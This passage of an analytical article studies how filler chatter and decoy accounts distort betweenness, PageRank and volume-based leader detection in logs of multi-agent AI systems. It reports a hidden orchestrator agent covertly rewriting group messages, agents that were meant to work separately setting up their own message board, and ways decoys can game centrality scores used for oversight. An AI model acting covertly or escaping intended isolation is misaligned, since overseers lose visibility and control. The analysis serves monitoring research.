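until $c$ reaches 10, and 0 from then on. The stable version thus replaces the cliff with a slope that ends at the same place. An analyst who follows a group over time would at least see the collapse coming. But the score is measured in units of length, so it also shrinks when a log simply gets longer: ten times as many messages of every kind make it ten times smaller.

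### Mixing link count and weight

One can also change how much the weights matter. Opsahl, Agneessens and Skvoretz (2010), in *Node Centrality in Weighted Networks*, define the length of a link with weight $w$ as $1/w^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$ only the number of links on a path counts, and at $\alpha=1$ the measure is the usual weighted betweenness.

For the ten-agent example under uniform chatter, the coordinator keeps all its paths as long as

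$$c<\frac{10}{2^{1/\alpha}-1}.$$

It therefore tolerates 3 filler messages per pair at $\alpha=0.5$, 9 at $\alpha=1$ and 24 at $\alpha=2$. The score still falls from 1 to 0 within two messages of each limit, because this is a shortest-path measure. A high $\alpha$ also hides real cooperation. At $\alpha=2$, two workers who exchange 7 necessary messages each way would still count as communicating through the coordinator.

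Opsahl and colleagues acknowledge that the right value of $\alpha$ is hard to determine. If the concern is that intermediaries control an exchange, they suggest giving more importance to the number of intermediaries, which means a low $\alpha$. That is sensible for clean data, but less filler is needed to distort the results when $\alpha$ is low.

Their version of degree degrades more gently. It multiplies degree and strength as $k^{1-\alpha}s^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the coordinator's score for outgoing messages is 9 times a worker's without filler and 2.3 times with one filler message per pair. The ratio drops sharply at first because one filler message per pair gives every agent the same degree. It then declines slowly, to 1.3 at 10 filler messages per pair, and never reaches 1. The choice of $\alpha$ also affects rankings in real logs. Among 32 researchers whose electronic messages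 date from 1978, one had written to 28 colleagues but sent only 155 messages. He ranked 4th at $\alpha=0$ and 19th at $\alpha=1$.

### Random-walk betweenness

To remove the jump at the threshold, a measure has to give some weight to longer routes. Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, models a message that moves at random from node to node until it reaches its target. A node's score is the net number of times the message passes through it, averaged over all pairs of start and target. "Net" means that a step forward and a later step back cancel out, since otherwise a node could score highly just because messages went back and forth through it.

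Newman showed that this equals the flow of electric current through a network of resistors. In *Centrality Measures Based on Current Flow*, Brandes and Fleischer (2005) state the measure for weighted graphs, with a link's weight as its conductance, so heavy links carry more current. They also note that it agrees with ordinary betweenness on any graph without loops, and the unpadded star has no loops. The method treats links as two-way, which makes no difference in the example. In a real log, however, the analyst would have to merge the two directions and lose the distinction between giving instructions and receiving reports.

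The example can be solved by hand. Let the coordinator's links have weight $w$ and those between workers weight $f$, and send one unit of current from one worker to another. By symmetry, the coordinator and the seven uninvolved workers all sit at the same voltage, halfway between the two ends. The current leaving the first worker then divides in proportion to $w$ for the coordinator, $f$ for each of the seven others and $2f$ for the direct link, which spans the full voltage difference. So the coordinator's score is

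$$\frac{w}{w+9f}.$$

Each worker's score is $f/(w+9f)$. Under uniform chatter, $w=10+c$ and $f=c$, which gives the last two columns below. The other columns show the coordinator's score on the shortest-path measures.

| Filler per ordered pair | Betweenness, no weights | Betweenness, length $1/w$ | Stable version | Random-walk, coordinator | Random-walk, each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
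| 1 | 0 | 1 | 58.9 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.190 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.099 |

Random-walk betweenness changes continuously and ranks the coordinator first at every level of uniform chatter. However, it does worse than weighted betweenness at low levels, where one filler message per pair nearly halves the coordinator's random-walk score but leaves its weighted betweenness unchanged. The loss is greater in larger groups because each additional worker adds another weak path around the coordinator. In a star of 100 agents with the same weights, one filler message per pair would cut the hub's score from 1 to 0.1, though each worker would score only 0.009.

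If only the workers send filler, the coordinator's lead disappears when $f$ reaches 10, at which point every link has the same weight. Weighted betweenness fails earlier, when $f$ reaches 5.

Flow betweenness, which Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991) proposed in *Centrality in valued graphs*, behaves much like the random-walk version. It treats weights as pipe capacities and measures the share of the maximum flow between other nodes that depends on a given node. The coordinator's score is $w/(w+8f)$, or 0.58 with one filler message per pair and 0.2 with ten.

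Some measures fall between the two extremes. Gurfinkel and Rikvold (2019), in *Absorbing Random Walks Interpolating Between Centrality Measures on Complex Networks*, give the walker a chance of dying on the way and count only the walks that arrive. The higher that chance, the more closely the surviving walks follow the shortest paths. An intermediate setting should soften the jump without losing as much to the first few greetings, but the analyst would have to choose it without knowing how much filler there is.

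### Finding brokers between groups

Message counts are enough to identify the coordinator of a star, so betweenness is more useful for finding an agent that sends little but connects groups that would otherwise have no contact. Newman similarly notes that betweenness usually tracks degree closely and is valuable for the few nodes where the two differ. Li and colleagues computed betweenness on Moltbook to find agents that mediate between weakly connected regions. In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents held 45.76% of the betweenness in the graph of links between agents, while the concentration of degree was only about 10% to 12%. This gap suggests a small set of connecting agents, some of which a ranking by number of contacts would miss.

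Brokers are even more exposed to decoy links than coordinators are. Suppose there are two groups of five agents, with a real link of weight 10 between every two members of the same group. A broker exchanges 10 messages each way with one contact in each group. There is no other traffic between the groups, so all 25 pairs that span them depend on the broker. Then two agents, one from each group and neither of them a contact, exchange a single greeting, which creates a decoy link. Without weights, the broker's credit falls from 25 pairs to 4, because most agents reach the other group faster through the decoy link.

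Weights preserve the broker's betweenness after that greeting and a second one. But a route of $h$ real links is shorter than a direct decoy link only if $f<w/h$, and routes through a broker tend to be long. The route between two ordinary members of different groups has four links. If those two members exchange 6 messages each way, the broker keeps 7 of its 25 pairs. Uniform chatter also displaces the broker with fewer messages here than in the star. The broker keeps all 25 pairs with 3 filler messages on every ordered pair, 9 pairs with 4, and one pair with 6. Random-walk betweenness again declines smoothly. With a single decoy link between the groups, the broker carries 81% of the flow between them when the link has weight 1 and 50% when it has weight 5.

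Decoy links can also create false brokers, and weights don't help in this case. If two groups have no real contact, an account that exchanges one message each way with a member of each group becomes the only route between them. Under both weighted and random-walk betweenness, it gets full credit for all 25 pairs, as the real broker did with ten times the traffic. In Li and colleagues' graph, a single comment creates a link, so an account that posts the same advertisement in many communities could look like one of the platform's main connectors. An analyst who finds a broker should check how much traffic its links carry before relying on its score.

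## PageRank under uniform chatter and decoy accounts

PageRank does not collapse at a threshold as betweenness does. If every agent devotes the same share of its messages to uniform chatter, the PageRank scores from the padded log exactly match those from the clean log with a lower damping factor. Decoy accounts are a bigger problem because they can give a false leader the highest PageRank score without any change in the real agents' behavior.

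### Chatter as a lower damping factor

Let $q_{uv}$ be the share of agent $u$'s real messages that go to agent $v$. In this notation, the PageRank equation is

$$P(v)=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_u P(u)\,q_{uv}.$$

Now suppose that every agent spreads a share $e$ of its messages evenly over all $n$ agents, itself included. The share of $u$'s messages that go to $v$ becomes $(1-e)\,q_{uv}+e/n$. Put this into the equation:

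$$P(v)=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_u P(u)\left[(1-e)\,q_{uv}+\frac{e}{n}\right].$$

The scores add up to 1, so the filler part of the sum is just $de/n$, the same for every agent. Moving it to the front gives

$$P(v)=\frac{1-d(1-e)}{n}+d(1-e)\sum_u P(u)\,q_{uv}.$$

This is the PageRank equation for the clean graph with damping factor $d(1-e)$. A PageRank equation has only one solution, so the padded graph has the same scores as the clean graph with that damping factor. They match because a walker that follows a filler message lands on a random agent, just as it would after a random jump.

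The result also limits how far the scores can stray from equality. Write $b=d(1-e)$. Subtracting $1/n$ from both sides gives

$$P(v)-\frac1n=b\left[\sum_u P(u)\,q_{uv}-\frac1n\right].$$

The bracket compares two ways of dividing a total of 1 among the agents, and their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) can't exceed 1. So the scores lie within $b$ of an even split. With $d=0.85$ and $e=0.9$, $b$ is 0.085, so the total score of any set of agents is within 0.085 of that set's share of the headcount.

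In the ten-agent example, the coordinator's score at damping factor $b$ is $(0.1+0.9b)/(1+b)$. At $b=0.085$ it is 0.163, down from 0.468 in the clean log.

Agents don't normally write to themselves, though. If the chatter goes only to the other $n-1$ agents, the same algebra gives a slightly lower effective damping factor,

$$\frac{d(1-e)}{1+de/(n-1)}.$$

With 10 filler messages on every ordered pair, filler makes up 90% of each worker's messages but only 50% of the coordinator's, so the equal-shares condition fails. The coordinator's lower filler share does not affect its score of 0.158, because its filler is split evenly among the nine workers, just as its real messages are. The score is slightly below 0.163 only because there are no self-messages.

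| Filler per ordered pair | Filler share of a worker's messages | Effective damping factor | Coordinator | Each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.468 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.278 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.078 | 0.158 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.099 |

The coordinator ranks first throughout.

Uniform chatter can change the order of agents on PageRank, although it never changes their order by message count. The same number of filler messages makes up a larger share of a quiet agent's outgoing messages than of a busy agent's, so it most weakens the support that comes from quiet agents. Suppose a group of nine agents has two leads. Four quiet agents send 10 messages each, all to lead A, and three busy agents send 100 each, all to lead B. Both leads write equally to these seven. PageRank ignores how much each sender writes,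 so in the clean log A scores 0.270 with four senders and B scores 0.207 with three. Adding one filler message from every agent to every other agent lowers A to 0.189 and raises B to 0.235, which puts B first.

### When a lower damping factor changes the order

Even when all agents pad in the same proportion, the order can change, because chatter lowers the effective damping factor, which determines how much earlier links in a chain of messages affect the score. When the factor is near zero, only direct senders count. Bressan and Peserico (2010), in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?*, call this limit weighted in-degree. An agent's weighted in-degree is the sum of the shares of mail that each other agent sends to it. Agents whose importance comes through intermediaries therefore lose the most from chatter.

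Suppose a group has a manager, a deputy, an aide and seven workers. The workers write only to the deputy, the deputy and the aide write only to the manager, and the manager writes equally to the aide and each worker. At a damping factor of 0.85, the manager scores 0.313 and the deputy 0.302. They tie at exactly 0.8, and the deputy leads below that. About 6% uniform chatter lowers the effective damping factor from 0.85 to 0.8, so a modest amount of greeting would be enough to rank the deputy above the manager. At 29% chatter, the deputy scores 0.286 and the manager 0.246.

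Bressan and Peserico proved that for any number $k$ and any interval of damping factors, however small, there is a graph whose top $k$ nodes appear in all $k!$ possible orders as the damping factor moves through the interval. In a graph of about two million nodes, moving from 0.850 to 0.851 can reverse the order of the top thousand. They built these graphs specifically for the proof, and a graph of ten agents can't produce such extreme changes, but trying a handful of damping factors still doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

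They also give a test that can show that one agent ranks at least as high as another at every damping factor. Each agent starts with a score of $1/n$ and repeatedly passes its score on in proportion to its messages, while a running total adds up the scores it has held. The first agent passes the test if its running total is at least as high as the second's after every step. The coordinator in the ten-agent example passes against every worker, so chatter in equal shares can never demote it. The manager fails against the deputy because its running total is lower after one step (0.3 against 0.8), although it is higher after two (1.01 against 0.89).

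How often this matters in real networks depends on which part of the ranking one looks at. *Discovering author impact* (2010) ranked authors by PageRank at several damping factors, and even the rankings at 0.85 and 0.15 had a correlation of 0.95. Lowering the factor from 0.85 to 0.15 is equivalent to adding uniform chatter to a clean log until it makes up 82% of the traffic. But the correlation over a whole list can stay high while the top ranks change. In a graph of 281,903 nodes, *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) found that raising the factor from 0.85 to 0.95 moved some of the top 50 nodes to as much as three times their original rank. Bressan and Peserico tested a snapshot of Italian websites and a citation network. Only 5% to 40% of the top $k$ nodes stayed in the top $k$ at every setting, and the smaller shares were near the top of the list, where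 an analyst would look for a leader.

### Undoing the chatter

An analyst who knows $e$ could recover the clean scores at 0.85 by raising the damping factor on the padded log to $0.85/(1-e)$, but this is below 1 only if chatter makes up less than 15% of messages.

Boldi, Santini and Vigna (2005), in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, write PageRank as a power series in $d$ and show that the usual step-by-step computation yields its coefficients. One run at a single damping factor therefore gives the scores at any other. Uniform chatter multiplies the $k$-th coefficient by $(1-e)^k$, so dividing by that number restores the clean series exactly. The division also magnifies any error in the coefficients, by a factor of a thousand for the third coefficient at 90% chatter.

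The analyst usually has to estimate $e$ first. If each agent sends only chatter to at least one other agent, $e$ is the share of the agent's messages on its lightest outgoing link, times $n-1$. In the ten-agent example with 10 filler messages per pair, this gives the correct value of 0.9 for the workers. For the coordinator it gives 1, as if everything it sent were filler, because it writes equally to everybody. This error has little effect. If the analyst treats the coordinator as silent and lets the walker jump at random from there, the coordinator's score is 0.490 instead of 0.468. With random filler, the lightest link is one that happened to receive little filler, so it underestimates $e$, much as it underestimates the common baseline for message counts.

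Avoiding a fixed damping factor doesn't solve the problem. *PureRank* (2025) describes the choice of damping factor as still "delicate and debated", and Boldi's *TotalRank* averages PageRank over all values from 0 to 1. But if a share $e$ of the log is uniform chatter, that average covers only the scores the clean log would give for damping factors from 0 to $1-e$.

Boldi and colleagues also warn against setting the damping factor close to 1. As it approaches 1 on a real web graph, the important pages in the core of the web end up with no score, and nearly all the score collects in groups of pages that link only to one another, a structure that decoy accounts can also form.

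### How much score decoy accounts can gain

On the web, people built thousands of pages to push up the PageRank of one target, a practice known as link spam. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, worked out the most that such a group can achieve if it controls only its own links. For $K$ pages and a target with no other connections, the target's maximum is

$$\frac{1-d}{K+1}\,(1+dK).$$

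The fraction in front is the score the target gets from random jumps alone. At the usual damping factor, each extra page adds 0.85 of that amount. The target reaches its maximum score only when every supporting page links to it and to nothing else. They proved that this also holds inside a larger graph, for the target's rank as well as its score. Links among the supporting pages only divert score from the target. An analyst therefore can't count on finding a tight cluster of accounts around a false leader, because the most effective supporters have no contact with one another.

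Decoy accounts can also distort PageRank with very little traffic. Suppose ten decoy accounts join the ten-agent example, and one of them, the false leader, exchanges a single message each way with each of the other nine. The false leader and the real coordinator now both score 0.234, though the decoys sent 18 messages and the real team sent 180. With an eleventh decoy account, the false leader outscores the coordinator, 0.245 to 0.223. Ranking by messages sent still puts the coordinator ahead, since it has sent 90 and the false leader 10.

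A simple bound covers every such arrangement. Take any set of agents that makes up a fraction $s$ of all agents, and let $\Pi$ be its total PageRank. Let $f$ be the flow into the set from outside: the sum of the outside agents' scores, each multiplied by the share of its messages that goes to the set. At each step the walker is in the set either because it jumped there, or because it followed a link from outside, or because it followed a link from another member. If $r$ is the flow that stays inside,

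$$\Pi=(1-d)\,s+d\,(f+r).$$

The set can't pass on more than it has, so $r\le\Pi$. Replacing $r$ by $\Pi$ and solving gives

$$\Pi\le s+\frac{d\,f}{1-d}.$$

*Maximizing PageRank via outlinks* (De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren, 2007) explains the multiplier $d/(1-d)$ as the maximum expected number of visits to the set by a walker who starts outside it, before the next jump. At $d = 0.85$ this is 5.67 visits, so a little attention from real agents can raise the set's total score considerably. If each of the nine real workers sends the false leader one greeting, $f$ is only 0.020, but the ten decoy accounts' total rises from 0.50 to 0.61. The false leader's score rises to 0.294 and the coordinator's falls to 0.174.

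The set reaches the bound only if its members never write to anyone outside it. If they send half their mail outside, the multiplier drops from 5.67 to about 1.5. The share of a high-scoring group's mail that leaves the group is therefore worth checking, although an honest team whose members write only to each other would look just as closed.

### Jumping only to trusted agents

The term $s$ comes from the random jumps, which hand every new account a small score for existing. An analyst can instead let the walker jump only to agents that are known to be genuine. If none of them is in the decoy set, the bound becomes

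$$\Pi\le\frac{d\,f}{1-d},$$

and the number of decoy accounts no longer matters. In the example, suppose that the analyst trusts only one ordinary worker, A:

| Jumps go to | Greetings to the false leader | Coordinator | False leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | None | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Any agent | One from each real worker | 0.174 | 0.294 |
| Worker A only | None | 0.459 | 0 |
| Worker A only | One from each real worker | 0.338 | 0.122 |

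The coordinator ranks first even though the analyst placed no trust in it. The nine greetings still give the false leader a far higher score than an ordinary worker's 0.032, because the multiplier on $f$ hasn't changed. Lowering the damping factor helps, since the multiplier falls to 1 at 0.5. Bressan and Peserico likewise suggest a value near 0.5 for trust systems, where wrongly trusting someone does more harm than overlooking someone.

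Uniform chatter weakens the defence of jumping only to trusted agents. If genuine agents send a share $e$ of their mail evenly to everyone, including decoys, a walker following one of these filler messages lands on a random account. At $e=0.9$ and $d=0.85$, this happens in 76.5% of its steps, while only 15% are jumps to trusted agents. The decoys regain most of the rank they had gained through their numbers. An analyst using trusted jumps should first remove broadcasts and other chatter.

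The method comes from web search. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen had an expert check a small set of sites. They then spread trust from the good ones along links, assuming that good pages seldom link to spam. They report that fewer than 200 checked sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, extended the idea with MaxRank, an algorithm that uses both known spam and known good pages. A walk's score rises by 1 on each visit to a known spam page and falls by 0.2 on each visit to a known good page. The algorithm may ignore some of the links on any page, for a penalty that grows with the share ignored, and it selects links to ignore so as to minimize the walk's average score. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to cut known spam off from known good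 pages, without helping to classify the rest. Pages from which a walk tends to build up a high score are suspected spam.

Fercoq tested MaxRank on 106 million British web pages. With thresholds set so that each method caught 80% of the spam, 87% of the pages MaxRank flagged were spam, against 30% for TrustRank and 13% for AntiTrustRank, which traces links backwards from known spam. These figures overstate how well all three methods perform, because the labelled pages they started from made up about 70% of the test set, so much of the spam they caught was already labelled. The comparison is still useful, since TrustRank and AntiTrustRank lost precision quickly beyond the labelled pages and MaxRank did not. But MaxRank needs examples of known decoys, which an analyst with a single team's log rarely has.

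### Which agent to trust

In a team of agents, the natural starting point is the agent that received the human's request. A decoy account can't easily fake having received it if the record of the request comes from outside the message log. The analyst could also start from the agent that delivered the accepted result, or from agents whose operators have been identified.

The choice of trusted agent affects the ranking. A trusted agent that gets all the jumps scores at least $1-d$, or 0.15 when $d = 0.85$, whatever it does. In a large group, that alone could put it first. If the trusted agent took the request and only passed it on, its high score would be an artefact of the method. Treating that score as evidence that the agent leads would be circular, so the ranking is informative mainly about the other agents. Repeating the calculation from several trusted agents is a useful check, because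 a real hub should rank near the top from most of them.

Starting the walker from a trusted agent can also give misleading scores for the rest of the group. If a second human gave other agents a separate task, and no chain of messages leads to them from the trusted agent, they score zero, just as the decoys do. If the trusted agent answers spam, or follows instructions that someone planted in a file it read, the walker goes straight from that agent to the decoys. Trusting more agents reduces the damage any one of them can do but makes it more likely that the set includes a bad one. On an open platform such as Moltbook, where one owner may run many accounts, choosing the trusted agents takes careful investigation before any score can be computed.

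### PageRank and in-degree as evidence

Agreement between centrality scores, which analysts often find reassuring, can be misleading, as *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its graph of 14,067 Moltbook accounts links each commenter to the author of the post. PageRank and in-degree had a correlation of 0.798 in this graph, and the account ranked first by PageRank had also received comments from the most other accounts (423).

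The correlation of 0.798 between PageRank and in-degree means that a linear relationship with in-degree accounts for about 64% of the variation in PageRank. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since an agent that many others write to may well be important. But some errors also affect both scores. Moltbook's interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so the graph lacks some of the links to the most popular authors, which can lower both of their scores. Many decoy accounts commenting on one author would raise both. If the errors were as closely correlated as the scores, averaging the two measures on a common scale would cut the error variance by only 10%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent.

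Uniform chatter lowers the effective damping factor, which moves PageRank even closer to weighted in-degree. Closer agreement between the two may therefore just mean that the log contains more filler. Disagreement is more informative. If an agent has a high PageRank but few correspondents, its score comes from a handful of senders, and the analyst can read their messages to find out whether they had any reason to write.

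## Does message volume show which agents lead?

The ten-agent example assumes that the leader handles most of the traffic. If real leaders don't, removing the filler won't help much, because a ranking based on even a clean log would put the wrong agent first. The evidence from recorded groups is limited. Agents that lead openly seem to write a little more than the others, and agents that lead in secret may write less. Counts of particular kinds of message, such as proposals or assignments, come closer to showing who leads than total counts do.

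### Leadership defined by volume

Some researchers define leadership by message volume. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues call an agent a leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. The coordinator in the ten-agent example qualifies, since it receives 90 messages and the average is 18. In a star of $n$ agents where every message gets a reply, the centre receives $n/2$ times the average. A three-agent star therefore can't have a leader under this rule, because its centre receives exactly 1.5 times the average.

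Filler can move agents across the threshold in either direction. Under uniform chatter, the coordinator stops counting as a leader at 14 filler messages per ordered pair. If all the filler goes to one worker instead, 21 messages make that worker a second leader. The rule is a reasonable way to describe how concentrated the traffic is, but showing whether the agents that receive the most messages also direct the others requires separate evidence of leadership to compare with the counts.

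### Visible and hidden leaders

The simplest sign of leadership that doesn't depend on message volume is being appointed leader. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, put groups of five agents through a 15-turn scenario in which an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a leader known to every agent, some had a leader that coordinated the group in secret, and some had no leader. The figures below come from 25 runs of each kind, all with long ethical instructions in the agents' prompts.

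| Role | Average words of public speech per run |
|---|---|
| Visible leader | 1,433 |
| Worker under a visible leader | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 981 |
| Worker under a hidden orchestrator | 1,143 |
| Member of a leaderless group | 1,336 |

On average, visible leaders spoke 195 more words than their workers, and hidden orchestrators spoke 162 fewer. Ranking agents by these averages would put the visible leader first and the hidden orchestrator last.

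The visible leader produced 22% of its group's words and the hidden orchestrator 18%, both close to the even share of 20%. If the four workers in each group had spoken equally, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.02 in both cases, so it would not show that the leader spoke the most in one kind of group and the least in the other.

An average worker could erase the visible leader's advantage by adding 13 words of filler per turn, about the length of a polite acknowledgement. The advantage was also not present in every run. Fukui reports a standardized difference of 0.80. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the leader would have spoken more than the average worker in about four runs out of five, and more than all four workers less often than that.

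Fukui's measure covers only public speech, which is a simpler explanation for the low figure for hidden orchestrators than reticence. The orchestrator acted through a different channel. At three fixed turns, it edited and redistributed the group's messages, and the workers received the result as an unsigned notice that team policy had changed. If an ordinary message log lists these notices under the system's name, the graph will also have no link from the orchestrator to the workers it was steering. A log that recorded which agent triggered each notice would add 12 deliveries per run, three to each of the four workers.

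The prompt told the orchestrator that members could not see its statements directly, which may also have kept it quiet. Fukui interprets the silence as a retreat into private deliberation, since private monologue made up 44% of the orchestrator's actions and only 11% of the workers'. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Some of the visible leader's 195 extra words may come from personality rather than the title. The agent in that role always had the personality of a cooperative leader, while one of the four workers was written as a silent observer. The comparison between visible leaders and hidden orchestrators doesn't have this problem, because the same character played both. But Fukui didn't plan any of these speech comparisons in advance, so they need to be replicated.

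An agent's title is also an imperfect standard for judging whether it leads. Destefanis and Aste's appointed coordinators never became communication hubs, and Fukui's word counts do not show whose suggestions the groups followed.

### Proposals that others adopt

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, measured an agent's authority by how close other agents' choices ended up to what it had proposed. They simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds, with two clans of six agents each and six agents without family ties. In each round, the agents made short speeches and proposed how others should divide their labour among three resources. Each agent then chose its own division and was free to ignore the proposals.

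The researchers then tested what predicted authority, using one observation per agent per round. The number of other agents an agent made proposals to was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.82 when all agents had the same skills and 0.78 when each group specialized in one resource. They found no robust effect of "communication intensity", which had coefficients of 0.046 and −0.005. The full model explained about 70% of the variation in authority, compared with about 10% for a version without proposals and communication.

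Communication intensity in this study is not a count of messages. A separate language model rated each speech from 0 to 10 for the complexity of its language and the information in it. Elaborate speeches did not bring authority, but frequent ones still might. Proposals were counted, using the agent's out-degree in a graph that contains only proposals. That count did track authority, so one kind of message volume was related to authority when limited to a relevant type of message.

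The definition of authority makes this relationship look stronger than it is. Ji and colleagues compute authority from proposals and set it to 0 for any agent that makes none to others, so agents that propose will tend to score higher than agents that don't, even if every recipient ignores them. A close match between a proposal and a choice doesn't prove influence either. The division of labour settled early in the simulation, and after that an agent could gain authority by telling specialists to keep doing what they were already doing.

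The count also gives every recipient the same weight. When skills were equal, only 6.9% of proposals went from one clan to the other, and clan members were least willing to follow proposals from the opposing clan. Three proposals to relatives would probably bring more authority than three to the opposing clan, though both give the same out-degree.

In this setting, an agent could propose plans to at most three others at a time, which would have limited padding. Most message logs come from systems without such a cap.

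### Assignments on a shared message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another on an improvised board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the board's first five days. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

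The investigators received a copy of the board containing 1.2 million entries. Most of these were pieces of files, which the agents had to split up because they could post only short entries. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. On average, a file took up 179 entries, while an agent wrote about 53 messages over the whole period. In a count of raw entries, posting one file would therefore add more than all the messages from three average agents. The agents wanted the files, so the pieces were not padding, but they would distort a message count in the same way that padding does.

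Even without the files, the total depends on what counts as a message. The figure of 63,000 matches the sum of three categories in METR's breakdown:

| Type of entry, July 7–13 | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The last two categories would bring the total to about 70,000. The investigators also rebuilt the traffic from the agents' transcripts and counted about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. They expect that figure to be too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

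The coordination category includes plans, task assignments and requests to hold off. It accounts for only about 0.3% of the 1.2 million entries, but an analyst looking for a leader would want to read these messages first. METR identified one major coordinator by its share of assignments, which was about 10% over the whole time the agent was active. This overall figure hides a decline, from closer to 20% on the first day to about 5% two days later, as the agent became less active and other coordinators took on more.

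The coordinator's assignments reached well beyond the agents it wrote to, because recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Still, an analyst who counted only the coordinator's own messages would miss the agents that received its assignments through others.

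The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, so its message count must have been well above the average of 53, and a ranking by volume might well have put it near the top. But an agent could also reach a high count by answering many questions or by running a script that posted log entries automatically, so the ranking would not have given the analyst a reason to choose the coordinator over the other heavy posters.

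Building a communication graph from the board would also have been difficult. METR used a strict rule to identify 24,778 messages as replies or notes to particular agents, and it suspects the rule missed many more. Other messages were open to anyone reading the board, so their recipients are unclear. The listed sender could also be wrong, because agents chose their own names and nothing stopped one from using another's, as at least one did by accident. Late in the period, 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, but they signed only 429 messages.

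The estimates of the coordinator's role are rough. AI models did most of the classification, and the investigators found errors in their work. The 10% share also compares numbers based on two different definitions of an assignment. The case is a good example of how to look for a coordinator, but it can't show how often the method succeeds, because nobody had an independent list of the real leaders.

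### Heavy posters on Moltbook

Moltbook has no shared task and no appointed leaders, so the question is whether the busiest accounts, or the ones that attract the most comments, influence the rest. An analyst first has to deal with a large amount of filler, though nobody added it to disguise a leader.

About a third of the messages in Holtz's data were exact duplicates. Seven templates made up a noticeable part of the platform's traffic. Holtz puts their share at 16.1% of all messages, but the printed counts for those templates add up to 9,639, which is 7.5% of the posts and comments. The most common template appeared 2,623 times.

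Filler from a few heavy posters can raise the Gini coefficient instead of lowering it. Suppose ten agents send 20 messages each, and two of them also each post 100 copies of an advertisement. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.40, the same value as in the ten-agent example with a coordinator. By this measure, a group of equals with two spammers would look as hierarchical as a group with a real leader. Moltbook's coefficient of 0.839 could therefore partly reflect spam, though the published totals aren't enough to determine how much.

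One owner may also run several accounts. If the same person owned both spamming accounts in this example, counting by owner would raise the coefficient to 0.49. If an owner instead spread the copies over many accounts, their activity would be hard to see in a ranking of accounts. Holtz could not verify that AI agents, rather than people or simple bots, wrote all of the content.

Weighting by length would introduce different errors. One short phrase, repeated over and over, appears about 81,000 times in Holtz's counts of word sequences. It may be spam or a model stuck in a loop. The accounts that posted it would look far more important in a graph weighted by tokens than in one weighted by messages.

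Ranking accounts by messages sent also gives different leaders than ranking them by messages received. In Holtz's reply network, the average account replied to 11.7 others and received replies from the same number, since every link has two ends. But the median account replied to only one other account and received replies from six. A small number of accounts wrote a large share of the comments and spread them across many others. These accounts would lead a ranking by messages sent, while popular authors would lead a ranking by messages received. Writing many comments did not guarantee attention, since 93.5% of comments got no reply.

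Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting leaders among popular authors. They built a separate graph for each day, linking commenters to the agents they answered and weighting each link by the number of comments. The top agents' share of total PageRank dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and no fixed set of agents remained at the top.

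The falling share is weak evidence on its own, because each account's portion of the random jumps shrinks as a platform grows. The turnover at the top is more convincing, although a single popular post could put an account first for a day. The researchers also asked on Moltbook which users were influential. The agents that replied did not agree on anyone and often relied on made-up references.

The same study tested whether commenting on a post influences what an agent writes later. For each comment, the researchers checked whether the commenter's next 20 posts were more similar to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were. On average they were not, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Upvotes and downvotes also had no visible effect on what agents wrote next.

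This is a serious problem for any measure based on comment counts, because commenting on a post doesn't seem to change what the commenter writes later. Removing every duplicate from the graph would not fix that. However, the test only measures influence on later writing, so it would miss a post that persuaded readers to buy something or install a tool if they kept writing about their usual subjects.

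### Central agents and the final opinion

In a discussion, one can ask whether the central agents determine where the group ends up. A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 gives a precise prediction. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$, and the network is well enough connected, all agents converge on

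$$\sum_i \pi_i\,x_i(0),\qquad\text{where}\quad \pi_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\pi_j .$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is agent $i$'s starting opinion and $\pi_i$ is its centrality, and the centralities sum to 1. The equation for $\pi_i$ is PageRank without the random jumps, where a walker moves from each agent to the agents it listens to. A central agent's starting opinion should therefore count for more in the final consensus.

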